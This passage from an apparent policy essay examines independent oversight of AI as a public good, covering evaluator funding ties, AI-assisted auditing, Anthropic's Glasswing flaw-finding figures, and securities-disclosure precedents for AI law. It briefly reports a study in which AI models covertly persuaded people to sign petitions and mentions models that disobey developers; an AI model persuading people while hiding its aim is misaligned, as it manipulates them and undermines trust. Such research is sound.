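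The pilots at OpenAI fit this picture. They focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. These matter a great deal to the public, but also to OpenAI, because a model that disobeys its developer endangers both. None of the four assignments concerns what happens to people when banks or welfare offices use the models. In September, OpenAI had also published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors to follow. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one of the principles was time to fix findings before publication. A delay can be sensible when a finding would help attackers, but a company should not be the only one to decide what assessors look for.

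Donations might give evaluators more freedom than contracts do, but many donors have close ties to AI companies. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) looks at the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association that had called on AI companies to use "meaningfully independent" evaluators. He describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities help to create evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Much of the money comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good as efficiently as possible and has long worried about AI. He asks how people would react if donors with stakes in BP and Shell paid for the organisations that inspected those companies.

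Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not, partly because it has too few staff and only the authority Anthropic allows it. He quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. He argues that an accountant with such ties might have to decline the audit.

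*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives also think the existing evaluators are too close to the companies. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. A METR spokesperson said he joined after the investigation ended. METR says it takes no money from the leading AI companies. People in the field point out that METR is small and that former employees of those companies are well suited to testing models.

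Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that in 2025 Transluce received 32% of its revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unconditional donations. The organization received nothing directly from AI developers and, as of November 2026, had done no paid evaluations. It refuses money that would give a donor editorial control, holds no shares in AI developers, and bars staff with a significant financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer's systems.

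These rules deal well with a donor who demands a favourable report, or an evaluator who owns shares in the company she is testing, but they cannot remove the organisation's own interest in pleasing the people who supply 38% of its income. That percentage may understate the dependence, because it counts only donors who worked for a developer when they gave. It excludes money from former employees and outside investors, even if their wealth depends on the same companies.

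Bak-Coleman documents ties but does not show that they have changed any finding. Some of the evaluators' behaviour is evidence against such influence. METR told readers that Anthropic had removed most of its best evidence, and Apollo complained publicly about OpenAI three weeks after its pilot was announced. But medicine gives some reason for worry. A 2017 Cochrane review found that drug and device studies sponsored by manufacturers were 27% more likely than other studies to report that the product worked. Influence over which subjects an evaluator takes up would be even harder to detect, because there would be no reports to examine on the subjects it passed over.

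Bak-Coleman's strongest point is about trust and does not depend on proof of bias. He uses METR's own test for a conflict of interest, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust an assessment materially less. Few voters can check an assessment themselves, so even an honest evaluator is of little use to them as a shortcut if they distrust it.

Evaluators have tried to agree on conditions that would protect their independence. Transluce's *Governance* lists a standard that the AI Evaluator Forum published in December 2025 and a September 2026 open letter on embedding evaluators, which has more than 200 signatories. The standard requires evaluators to publish a conflict-of-interest policy, and Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI. Enforcing such conditions is itself a free-rider problem. All evaluators would benefit if each refused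 weak terms, but one that refuses alone loses access, and the company can invite another. Apollo accepted OpenAI's terms even though it had said they fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

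## Whether cheap AI analysis ends the undersupply

Evaluators depend on large payers partly because skilled analysis is expensive, and AI is making much of it cheap. In the earlier monitoring example, cutting the cost of a step from 500 to 1 did not end the undersupply, but the shortfall stops mattering if the cost keeps falling.

| Cost of a step | Steps one firm buys alone | Steps the firms should have | Net benefit they miss |
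|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 3 | 2,000 |
| 1 | 2 | 11 | 989 |
| 0.001 | 11 | 21 | 2 |

At a cost of 0.001, one firm buys eleven steps and the other 999 free-ride, but the firms as a group lose almost nothing. Free-riding does little harm when one contributor can afford nearly all the oversight worth having. If an AI system can read every filing, log and budget for a few dollars, that contributor could be a volunteer with a laptop, and premise 5 would be false.

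Citizens could also ask an AI assistant instead of studying. On the earlier figures, making a voter 5 percentage points more likely to choose well on AI oversight is worth $15 to the country. An evening of study might take $60 worth of her time, while five minutes of questions would take less than $2 worth. An altruist would therefore ask the questions but not spend the evening studying. A voter who counts only her own gain, a small fraction of a cent, would do neither.

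### Learning by asking

People do seem to learn from asking AI about politics. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports randomised trials with 2,858 people. Conversations with AI increased belief in true statements and reduced belief in false ones about as much as searching the internet did. But people have had free search engines for decades, and most still know little about how institutions work. To change that, AI would have to save them time or reach people who never searched.

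There are hints that cheap AI analysis can help some people who lack confidence in their political abilities. *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025) tested a chatbot that helps people decide how to vote. Users mostly agreed that they understood the political landscape better afterwards, with a median rating of 5 out of 7. People with fairly low confidence in their political abilities had about 2.5 times the odds of reporting a larger gain than the most confident. Daily chatbot users also had 2.4 times the odds of people who rarely or never used one, so the benefit may go largely to those already comfortable with AI. Users rated their own learning, and a fluent conversation can leave people feeling better informed than they are.

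*Learning Through Dialogue* (2026) measured knowledge and confidence separately, before and after people in the United States and India discussed subjects such as crime rates and unemployment with a chatbot. Its main finding is that engagement and efficacy matter more than explanations. An excellent explanation of a lending model may therefore do little for a citizen who skims it.

Most people don't ask AI about politics. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that politics makes up only 3–4% of conversations in two large collections of chats, and that users mostly want help with a practical task. The political share is higher in countries with more constrained media and internet access, which suggests that AI matters most where other information is hard to get. These comparisons are descriptive, however, and these countries differ from others in many other ways.

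### AI in newsrooms, audits and evaluations

Professionals have more reason to use AI for oversight than ordinary voters do. CalMatters, a non-profit newsroom in California, collects what state legislators say in hearings, how they vote and who gives them money, and uses AI to suggest stories to its reporters. A measure Californians passed in 2016 helps by requiring the legislature to post recordings of its public meetings within 24 hours. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) describes a chatbot in Uganda that summarises public-sector audit reports for people who would never read them in full. In both cases, someone had already made the records public, and AI made them easier to use.

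Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, went further and built AI judges that apply experts' judgement to how AI models report the news. Experts explained how they evaluate an answer, the researchers turned this into written standards, and other experts used the standards to label a set of answers. On neutrality, the judge scored 0.86 against the experts' consensus, where 1 would mean no misses and no false alarms. On source quality, a leading model without the experts' standards did much worse than the calibrated judge, and rewriting its instructions did not close the gap.

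Most of the researchers work for Forum AI, which develops these judges, so they have a stake in the result. If the result holds up elsewhere, evaluation will have a high fixed cost and a very low cost per check. The fixed cost included several hundred hours of expert interviews across various fields, and somebody has to pay for more interviews for each new field. Goldfarb and colleagues also argue that better AI cannot make a company a credible judge of its own products.

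### What remains expensive

Even when analysis is free, the cost of other inputs can prevent oversight. In the monitoring example, suppose that 450 of the original 500 cost of a step was for analysis, and the other 50 was for obtaining records and getting faults corrected. Free analysis cuts the cost of a step to 50, but one firm still gains only 2 from the first step, so no firm buys it. As a group, the firms would now do best with six steps instead of three, and the net benefit they miss rises from 2,000 to about 3,640. Free analysis has made the undersupply worse, because spending on records and corrections would now achieve more.

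Software security is a good test, since AI finds flaws very cheaply and outsiders can count what happens after the flaws are found. Much of the world's software relies on open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and use, and whose maintainers are often volunteers. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that on one academic test, AI models went from finding under 20% of flaws in early 2025 to over 85% in 2026.

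In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations a powerful model to search for flaws. Anthropic also reports flaws to open-source projects and publishes running totals. These were the totals on 2 November:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws proposed by models | 37,966 |
| Candidates that outside reviewers had checked | 6,376 |
| Checked candidates that were valid | 6,009 |
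| Flaws reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Flaws that maintainers had patched | 629 |

VulnCheck's critical review, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), counts fewer repairs. It relies on Anthropic's public ledger of individual reports, in which Anthropic had marked 217 flaws as fixed. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) adds that maintainers had received reports of 4,866 more. Between VulnCheck's September and November reviews, Anthropic added 11,813 candidates and marked 15 more flaws as fixed.

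Cornelißen (2026) explains the discrepancy in *Glasswing*. The total of 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers released a fix, whether or not they replied to Anthropic, so it is the better measure of repair. Neither number includes flaws that companies such as Microsoft found in their own products and patched quietly. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells data on software flaws and ends its review with an advertisement. Even on the more favourable count, maintainers had patched only about one reported flaw in eight.

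That share will probably rise, because the ledger gained 4,613 entries between the two reviews and many of the reports may be recent. But some of the delay is harder to reduce. Anthropic acknowledged in November that some serious flaws had passed its 90-day deadline for publication, and gave the maintainers another 30 days.

Human attention is the bottleneck both at Anthropic and among the software maintainers who receive its reports. By October, people at Anthropic had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities. The company then launched a scanner that sends reports to maintainers who sign up, before any person has checked them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) notes that some of these reports may be wrong and that maintainers have to sort them. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer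 tool, rejected 19 of 34 such reports, rated six as minor and had yet to assess the other nine. Analysis became cheaper for Anthropic partly because volunteers took over the checking.

Anthropic's own systems fared much better. The company says it has fixed more than 18,000 internal security issues, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). An internal issue may be much smaller than a flaw in a public project, so the counts are not strictly comparable. But the theory of public goods predicts this contrast. Anthropic can order repairs to its own systems, pay for them and benefit from them, while an open-source maintainer who repairs a flaw mainly protects strangers.

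AI may also make flaws easier to fix. Anthropic says in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) that models can now help develop fixes, and promises to send a patch or a workaround with each report where possible. It will also cut its disclosure deadline for serious flaws to 30 days for reports sent from January 2027, because other people's models are increasingly likely to find the same flaws. If the same maintainers then patch most of the reported flaws within the new deadline, software will become strong evidence against premise 5. If the backlog keeps growing, finding more flaws will mostly have created more work, and will have given attackers a longer list of unpatched flaws once the deadlines expire.

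Checking flaws carefully before reporting them also seems to help. Cornelißen runs a small AI-based search for flaws and says that maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 it reported. He credits confirming every flaw first, which takes time and limits how many he can report.

### Audits that need permission

Software is an easy case because the code is public, an expert can demonstrate a flaw by exploiting it, and maintainers have the authority to change the code. Auditors of government AI systems often have none of these advantages. Galdon Clavell and Magaard review a decade of work by Eticas, an auditing organisation, in Latin America, Africa and Asia. They found fewer than 20 published independent audits and assessments of working systems across these regions in ten years, although researchers have documented 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone.

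Cost does not explain the shortage, they argue, because small teams with modest budgets found something worth fixing in every system they examined. One system was a national model that scored 3.9 million children for risk. Its developers reported a high score of 0.94 on a measure of how well it ranked children. But at the threshold that triggered alerts, it missed about one in four of the children whom the authorities had separated from their families. It also scored 16- and 17-year-olds, although its training data included none. More fundamentally, the developers chose to predict separation because it was the easiest outcome to predict, so the model tended to overlook abused children whom the authorities had never noticed.

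Eticas delivered that audit in March 2020. The institutions that commissioned it never released it, and the auditors do not know whether anyone acted on it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard write that everything in their record "happened at a funder's discretion". Developers who cooperated and fixed problems gained no certificate, government contract or better funding for doing so.

Two other cases show how much oversight depends on legal power. Amnesty International tried to audit a welfare system in the Indian state of Telangana but could not get access to it. In Buenos Aires, civil-society groups went to court over a facial recognition system that officials could legally use only to find fugitives. Experts appointed by the court found that officials had used it to search for more than 15,000 other people, and the system was ruled unconstitutional. AI might have read the search logs faster than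 the experts did, but it could not have forced the city to hand them over.

Eticas stands to gain from more audits, and Galdon Clavell and Magaard do not publish budgets showing what its own audits cost. They also admit that the work is inexpensive for them partly because they have done several hundred audits and assessments. But an unpublished report or a refused request for access is an obstacle however little an audit costs.

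Auditors can often learn more from what happened to people than from a model's internal workings, which favours volunteers, and communities have collected such evidence themselves. A residents' group could, for example, gather its members' refused loan applications and have AI look for a pattern. But someone would still have to persuade hundreds of people to share their finances. The group would also need to know what happened to similar applicants whom the bank accepted, and only the bank may have those records.

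### Agreeing on what to believe

If the residents' AI concludes that the bank discriminates and the bank's AI concludes that it does not, a legislator still has to decide which analysis to believe, however little each one cost.

AI might make agreement easier. In a preregistered experiment, *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), American Democrats and Republicans talked with a chatbot about a political issue that mattered to them. Conversations that challenged their expectations of the other party reduced polarisation. People who dislike each other less may be more willing to accept an inconvenient audit, though they could still disagree about what counts as fair lending.

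The same technology can also serve whoever controls it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) tested AI models instructed to persuade people to sign real British petitions without revealing that aim, and found that they could move people to act. A citizen who asks an AI assistant about an issue instead of studying it herself therefore has to trust the company that configures the assistant. If that company also sells the bank its lending system, she needs an independent source as much as she did before.

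### Checkers with the same blind spots

A volunteer who can't examine an AI system's work personally may ask a second AI system to do it. Catalini and colleagues call this a tempting shortcut that creates false confidence. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 mistakes, including 300 that neither it nor the checker can recognise. If the checker catches 90% of the others, it finds 630. A second checker with the same blind spots finds 63 more, and a third finds about six. Anyone who saw these numbers fall would conclude that the work was almost clean, although about 300 mistakes remain.

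Using models from different developers, along with formal proofs and human spot checks, would reduce the overlap in what models miss. The size of this overlap is uncertain today. Anthropic reports that different finders increasingly come across the same software flaws. This would happen if models searched in similar ways and missed the same things, or if they were all getting better.

Operators can use cheap AI too. A bank might publish ten times as many pages about its lending system. A volunteer's AI could read them all, but if it flagged one page in a hundred for her to judge, she would have ten times as much work. The bank could also run the volunteer's tools on its documents before publishing them and rewrite whatever was flagged. Companies did something similar when the tools were much simpler. In *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (2023), Cao, Jiang and colleagues found that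 American companies whose filings attracted many automated readers cut back on words that a widely used list classed as negative. Today's models are harder to fool with a change of vocabulary, but they can also help a company find wording that escapes notice.

### Questions without a checkable answer

AI may also remain weaker at the kind of analysis oversight needs most. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and its performance on open-ended ones. When they and their collaborators asked AI agents to do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly and plan to repeat such tests with newer models.

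Many oversight questions have answers that are easy to verify, such as whether a bank charged the interest rate in its contracts, but whether the child-welfare model was predicting the right thing is an open-ended question. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026), Taylor, who set up the American government's centre for AI standards and now runs an AI company, calls for public, standardised tests that include formal checks of reasoning. Taylor's reason is that the capacity to check AI is growing more slowly than AI itself. Such tests would help most with questions that already have a definite answer.

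Rejected research papers are only indirect evidence about auditing. A better test would be to give AI agents the child-welfare model's records without telling them what to look for. If the agents noticed the badly chosen target as reliably as the missing age groups, the chasm would matter much less for oversight.

### An AI representative for everyone

So far, people have had to act on AI analysis themselves. A more ambitious proposal would give everyone a faithful AI representative that reads records, files complaints and bargains with other people's representatives. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks such representatives would largely solve gradual disempowerment if everyone had one and it controlled their assets and power.

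*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* similarly suggests that representatives could fix many of the oversight problems in government. It argues that coordination should be fairly easy, since governments can regulate companies and only a few states and companies lead in AI, and that truthful AI would warn their leaders of approaching disaster. But this argument mainly concerns a few dozen powerful people, who have good reason to protect their own position. It is less reassuring for millions of borrowers, and the essay also describes the concentration of power in a small elite as a serious risk.

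Kulveit (2025), who was also lead author on *Gradual Disempowerment*, replied to the proposal in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*. He agrees that representatives would help somewhat, but expects companies and states to have them too, with far more computing power. A person who sues a large company today faces better-paid lawyers, but can sometimes outwit them because they are human too. A cheap AI system may have little chance against an expensive one. Even if all the representatives were equally capable, a company's representatives could share information and pursue one goal, while citizens' representatives would serve people who want different things. Kulveit concludes that people would still need something like a state whose aim is to empower its citizens.

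Duvenaud, another of the paper's authors, is less certain. He thinks the dispute depends on whether collective action problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together. In his example, several small states in an arms race each acquire a superb AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race. They might instead compete to make irreversible threats first, or the weaker ones might reject a complicated treaty because they fear it contains a trap.

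For public goods, Samuelson's problem gives some reason to side with Kulveit. AI representatives could bring a thousand firms together in seconds, which would remove the cost of negotiating. But a representative faithful to its firm would still understate the firm's benefit to keep the firm's bill down, and might do so more convincingly than a person could.

Experiments could settle part of this. Researchers could have AI representatives of unequal ability bargain on people's behalf over a shared project, such as an audit that would embarrass the strongest party. Greenblatt's view would gain support if weaker representatives got nearly as good a deal as stronger ones, and if groups funded more of the project as all their representatives improved. Kulveit's would gain support if computing power determined the terms, or if improving the representatives mainly made them better at free-riding.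 Outside the laboratory, Greenblatt's view would gain support if borrowers with ordinary AI assistants began to win corrections from banks without any new law. Kulveit's research group began studying how AI systems bargain and compromise, but had to cut the work back almost to nothing for lack of funding.

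## Securities disclosure and accounting standards as precedents for compulsory legibility

Investors in the 1920s needed financial information that only companies had, just as a residents' group that suspects a bank of discrimination needs the bank's records. The United States Congress made disclosure compulsory after the crash of 1929. The Securities Act of 1933 required companies to publish detailed information before selling new shares or bonds to the public. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 required companies listed on stock exchanges to keep reporting afterwards, and created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to enforce both laws. Economists have argued ever since about whether compulsory disclosure is worth its cost.

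### What the two Acts built

Under the 1933 Act, a company files a registration statement with the SEC and gives investors a prospectus. The 1934 Act requires regular reports, which include managers' pay and any large deals between the managers and the company. The SEC does not decide whether the shares are a good investment, so a company may sell bad shares as long as it tells buyers what is wrong with them. *The Economics of Securities Regulation* (Mahoney, 2021) contrasts this with the "merit review" in some state laws, which lets an official block an offering that seems unfair.

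The Acts also made it riskier to make false statements. Fraud was already illegal, and Mahoney warns against comparing regulation with a world without law. But Congress thought ordinary fraud suits were too hard to win. Under the 1933 Act, investors can recover losses if the registration statement contained an important falsehood, usually without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. Directors, underwriters and accountants are also liable unless they can show that they took reasonable care, which gives people besides the company's managers a reason to check what it publishes.

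An independent accountant must certify the accounts a company discloses. In Senate hearings in 1933, Arthur Carter, a leader of the profession, said that accountants audit companies' financial controllers. When a senator asked who audited the accountants, Carter replied, "Our conscience." The profession largely supervised itself until 2002, when the Sarbanes-Oxley Act set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect auditors.

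Common accounting standards let people compare what different companies report. Without them, suppose two companies each earn $12 million before paying for a $10 million machine that will last ten years. One charges the whole cost to this year and reports a profit of $2 million. The other charges a tenth of it and reports $11 million. Both are honest, but a reader who sees only the profits will think the second company is far more successful. Congress gave the SEC authority over the form of accounts, and the SEC has mostly let private bodies write the rules. The Financial Accounting Standards Board has filled that role since 1973.

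Without a shared accounting standard, a careful investor could still restate companies' figures to compare them. If that takes two hours per company, 1,000 investors comparing the same 100 companies would spend 200,000 hours. If following a standard takes each company 200 hours, the 100 companies would spend 20,000 hours in total. In practice, most investors would never restate the figures, so without a standard only a few professionals would learn much from the accounts.

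AI disclosures are now hard to compare because companies can calculate the same measure in different ways. Suppose two banks each use an AI system that refuses 1,000 of 10,000 applicants, 100 of them wrongly. The first bank divides its mistakes by all applications and reports an error rate of 1%. The second divides by refusals and reports 10%. A law that only required banks to publish their error rates would leave borrowers believing that the second bank's system was ten times worse.

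### Would companies have disclosed enough anyway?

Two 1984 articles in the *Virginia Law Review* still set out the main positions. John Coffee argued in *Market Failure and the Economic Case for a Mandatory Disclosure System* that securities research is a public good. An analyst who discovers that a company is worth more than its share price can profit by buying shares, but her buying raises the price, and other investors get part of her discovery for free. She therefore does less research than investors as a group would want.

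Coffee also thought that analysts waste effort by duplicating one another's work. If fifty analysts each spend $20,000 establishing a figure that the company could publish for $5,000, they spend $1 million in total. In his account, compulsory disclosure works like a subsidy because it gives analysts information cheaply and lets them concentrate on interpreting it. Coffee did not trust managers to disclose this information voluntarily, even when shareholders would benefit. Managers who plan to buy the company themselves, for example, would want its share price to be low.

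Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel were more sceptical in *Mandatory Disclosure and the Protection of Investors*. A company that wants capital already has a reason to disclose, because investors will pay less for its shares if it stays silent (the unravelling argument). It can also end the duplication by publishing the figure, which benefits its shareholders by raising the share price. Information being a public good therefore does not prove that companies publish too little of it.

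Easterbrook and Fischel took more seriously the benefits of disclosure that a company cannot collect. A retailer's sales figures help investors value other retailers and help those retailers plan. Each company that adopts a common format also makes the others' accounts more useful. Easterbrook and Fischel accepted that such effects could justify compulsion, but doubted that anyone had shown that the gains exceeded the costs. They also noted that complicated rules suit large companies, lawyers and accountants.

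Easterbrook and Fischel's scepticism about compulsory disclosure applies less to AI lending than to company accounts, because most of the benefit of an open lending system goes to people outside the bank. Their reason for trusting voluntary disclosure is therefore weak in this case, and the argument for compulsion that they found most persuasive is strong.

A third account, Mahoney's *Mandatory Disclosure as a Solution to Agency Problems*, concentrates on dishonest agents and traces compulsory disclosure to Victorian company promoters. A promoter could form a company, choose its directors, and have them use investors' money to buy his own mine at three times its value. English judges responded by making promoters reveal such interests, Parliament extended the duty in 1900, and Congress borrowed heavily from the English statutes. Mahoney thinks that disclosure rules work best when they expose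 this kind of self-dealing, and that the SEC was wrong to move towards forecasts and estimates of current value.

If he is right, the safest rules to copy for AI would be those about past conduct and conflicts of interest, such as what a lending system did last year and who paid its evaluator. Compelling developers to forecast catastrophic risk would be much less promising. Yet the catastrophes that worry people most have no past record to report, so a law limited to past events would miss them.

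### Measuring the effects

The economist George Stigler made the first serious attempt to test the SEC's registration rules in 1964. He compared new industrial shares issued in 1923–1928, before the SEC existed, with those issued in 1949–1955, tracking their prices relative to the market for five years. A share that rose from $20 to $30 while the market doubled would count as a 25% loss. He concluded that the rules had made no important difference to the quality of new shares.

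The data do not support Stigler very well. Seligman, who defends compulsory disclosure, reports that Irwin Friend and Edward Herman corrected errors in Stigler's tables and found that the later shares did better in all five years after issue. In Stigler's own recalculation, they did better in four of the five years, though some of the differences were not statistically significant. Stigler had also ignored dividends and had not matched shares by how strongly they react to market movements.

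Both sides agreed that the prices of new shares varied less in the later period. Friend and Herman took this as a sign that buyers had better information and met fewer surprises. Stigler thought that the SEC had simply kept risky companies out. Comparing the two periods cannot settle who was right, because much else changed between the boom of the 1920s and the 1950s.

George Benston's 1973 study avoided that problem by comparing companies in the same years. By his count, 62% of a large sample of companies on the New York Stock Exchange already published their sales before the 1934 Act required it. If investors had badly needed the figure, shares in the other 38% should have behaved differently once those companies had to publish it. Benston found no significant effect. However, companies that withheld their sales had usually published their profits, so investors may have learned little new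 about them from the Act. And if the law deterred fraud generally, both groups would have benefited, and comparing them would not reveal the benefit. Friend and Randolph Westerfield challenged Benston's analysis in the same journal.

A change in the law in 1964 made a better test possible. Until then, the reporting rules covered companies listed on exchanges but not those whose shares traded "over the counter", through dealers. Congress extended the rules to over-the-counter companies with more than $1 million in assets and at least 750 shareholders, a threshold that later fell to 500. In *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments*, Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen (2006) compared the newly covered companies with listed companies, which already had to report.

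Shares in the companies with the most new reporting to do rose by about 3.5% more than expected in the weeks around the announcement that they had begun to comply. From the law's first proposal until it took effect, these shares outperformed those of listed companies by 11.5% to 22.1%. These two separate measures suggest that investors valued the rules, although the longer period leaves more room for other causes, and share prices reflect what investors expected, which may differ from what they eventually got.

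The result also raises the question of why managers did not disclose before Congress required it, if disclosure made their shareholders so much richer. Greenstone and colleagues suggest that compulsory disclosure made managers focus more on shareholders' interests. That fits Mahoney's explanation about unfaithful agents better than the one about public goods. For AI, it suggests that compulsion can help even when openness would benefit the company, if the people who decide on it would rather not be watched.

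Bushee and Leuz (2005), in *Economic Consequences of SEC Disclosure Regulation*, provide clearer evidence that disclosure benefits other companies. They studied the OTC Bulletin Board, a quotation system for small companies. A new rule, phased in over the year to June 2000, removed any company that did not file current financial reports. About three-quarters of the companies that had not been filing left the board. Dealers could still quote their shares elsewhere, such as on the Pink Sheets, according to the SEC's *OTC Bulletin Board (OTCBB) Eligibility Rule* (2004).

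Companies that began filing became easier to trade. Companies that were already filing also became easier to trade, and their share prices rose, although their own duties had not changed. Perhaps investors could now compare them with more companies, the external benefit that Easterbrook and Fischel described. Or perhaps the board's reputation improved because the most secretive companies had left. The second explanation should worry anyone who wants to copy the rule, because outsiders learned nothing more about the companies that left.

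Small companies left because much of the cost of filing is fixed. If reports cost $200,000 a year, they take 40% of the profit of a company that earns $500,000 and 0.02% of the profit of one that earns $1 billion. Regulators were also slow to stop companies from avoiding disclosure this way. As the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *When Disclosure Pays* explains, dealers kept quoting shares in many over-the-counter companies that provided no regular public accounts, until the SEC amended another rule to tie quotation to disclosure.

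The better-designed studies therefore support mandatory disclosure for companies large enough to bear the cost, and suggest that some of the benefit goes to people outside the company. They provide much less evidence on whether today's long and detailed American rules are worth their cost.

The SEC has required quarterly reports since 1970. In September 2025 President Trump called for half-yearly reports instead, and the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, backed a rule that would let companies choose between the two. Supporters argue that quarterly reports make managers neglect long-term investment. Britain offers a partial test, because it began requiring quarterly reports in 2007 and dropped the requirement in 2014. Suresh Nallareddy, Robert Pozen and Shivaram Rajgopal found no clear effect on investment from either change, and fewer than one company in ten had stopped reporting quarterly by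 the end of 2015. Investors who are used to a report expect a company to explain why it has stopped issuing it.

### What AI law requires

American states and the European Union have started to compel disclosure from AI developers. The table gives the main duties as legislators enacted them.

| Law | Who must disclose | What | To whom | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train; fuller duties above $500 million in revenue | Safety framework; a report on each new model; serious incidents, normally within 15 days; summaries of risk from internal use | The public; for incidents and internal use, the state's emergency services office | No routine inspection; the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation |
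| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large developers of similar models | Safety framework; serious incidents within 72 hours | The public; for incidents, the state | A new office in the financial regulator; the attorney general can seek up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act, duties on general-purpose models | Providers of such models; fuller duties for those that pose "systemic risk" | Technical documentation; a summary of training data; for the riskiest models, test results and serious incidents | The summary to the public; documentation to the EU's AI Office on request and, in part, to firms building on the model | The AI Office, which can demand information, test models and seek fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover |

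SB 53 contains two of the four parts of the securities system, filings and penalties for false statements. A developer may not make misleading public statements about catastrophic risk from its models, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. But only the attorney general can sue, whereas thousands of investors and their lawyers look for false statements in a prospectus. The law sets no common format for the frameworks and does not require audits. An earlier draft would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. Developers may also redact trade secrets, but must describe what kind of information they left out and why.

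The EU has gone further towards a common format and outside checks. Providers of general-purpose models must use a template to summarise their training data, and the AI Office can appoint independent experts to examine a model. Its power to fine these providers began only in August 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how it will use that power.

The American laws cover a narrow range of risks. Under SB 53, catastrophic risk means events such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage. This definition would not cover a lending system that quietly stopped serving a town. The EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk includes effects on fundamental rights and on society as a whole, and separate rules in the Act classify credit scoring as high-risk.

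SB 53 also requires large developers to summarise the catastrophic risks of using their models internally, though the summaries go to the state and are not public. If the law covered only released models, a developer could escape it by using its best model only in-house, much as a small company could escape the Bulletin Board rule by moving to the Pink Sheets.

In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed stronger legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Leading developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and let evaluators work inside the company. The government could block risky training, and developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The power to block training is closer to merit review than to the federal securities Acts, because officials would judge the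 project itself as well as what the company said about it.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The history of securities law gives that charge some support, because fixed costs drove away small companies while large ones could easily pay them. Mahoney points out that people who think regulation serves the public will see such costs as an unfortunate side effect, while those who think it serves the industry will see them as its purpose. A revenue threshold like California's addresses part of the objection by sparing small developers, but it doesn't help a company just above the threshold that competes with one fifty times its size.

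### Carrying the audit over to AI

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe what an equivalent of the financial audit could look like for leading AI developers. They argue that publication alone is not enough, because developers have good reasons to keep some details secret and outsiders need expertise to interpret the rest. Financial audits handle secrecy by letting the auditor read the company's ledgers while the public gets the accounts and the auditor's opinion. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar split, with full reports for boards and in some cases regulators, and shorter ones for everyone else.

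Brundage and colleagues define four assurance levels, which indicate how much the auditor took on trust. At the lowest level, the auditor relies heavily on what the company says and mostly examines particular systems. At the highest, the auditor can rule out serious deception by the company. Similarly, a financial auditor takes less on trust when she asks the bank to confirm a company's cash balance instead of accepting the company's word. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level, which matches the best current practice, for leading models in general. They recommend that the most advanced developers move to the second level soon. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at the third or fourth level.

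Other proposals address familiar weaknesses in financial auditing. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, wait before moving between audit and industry jobs, and work on standard terms so that companies could not shop for a lenient auditor. A non-profit modelled on the PCAOB would audit the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. Audit conclusions would also expire when the facts behind them changed. This matters more for AI than for annual accounts, which cover a year that has ended, because a developer can alter a model the week after an auditor approves it.

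Many of the contributors work for organisations that carry out evaluations or could sell audits, so they have an interest in the demand for these services. They acknowledge the largest gap, which is that auditors need meaningful standards to audit against. Accountants can judge whether a company recorded a machine correctly because a rule specifies how to do it, but no comparable rule specifies how much misbehaviour by an AI agent is acceptable. The proposal also leaves out companies that only use other developers' models, so an audit of the model behind a bank's lending system would not show how the bank treats its applicants.

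### No price and no paying readers

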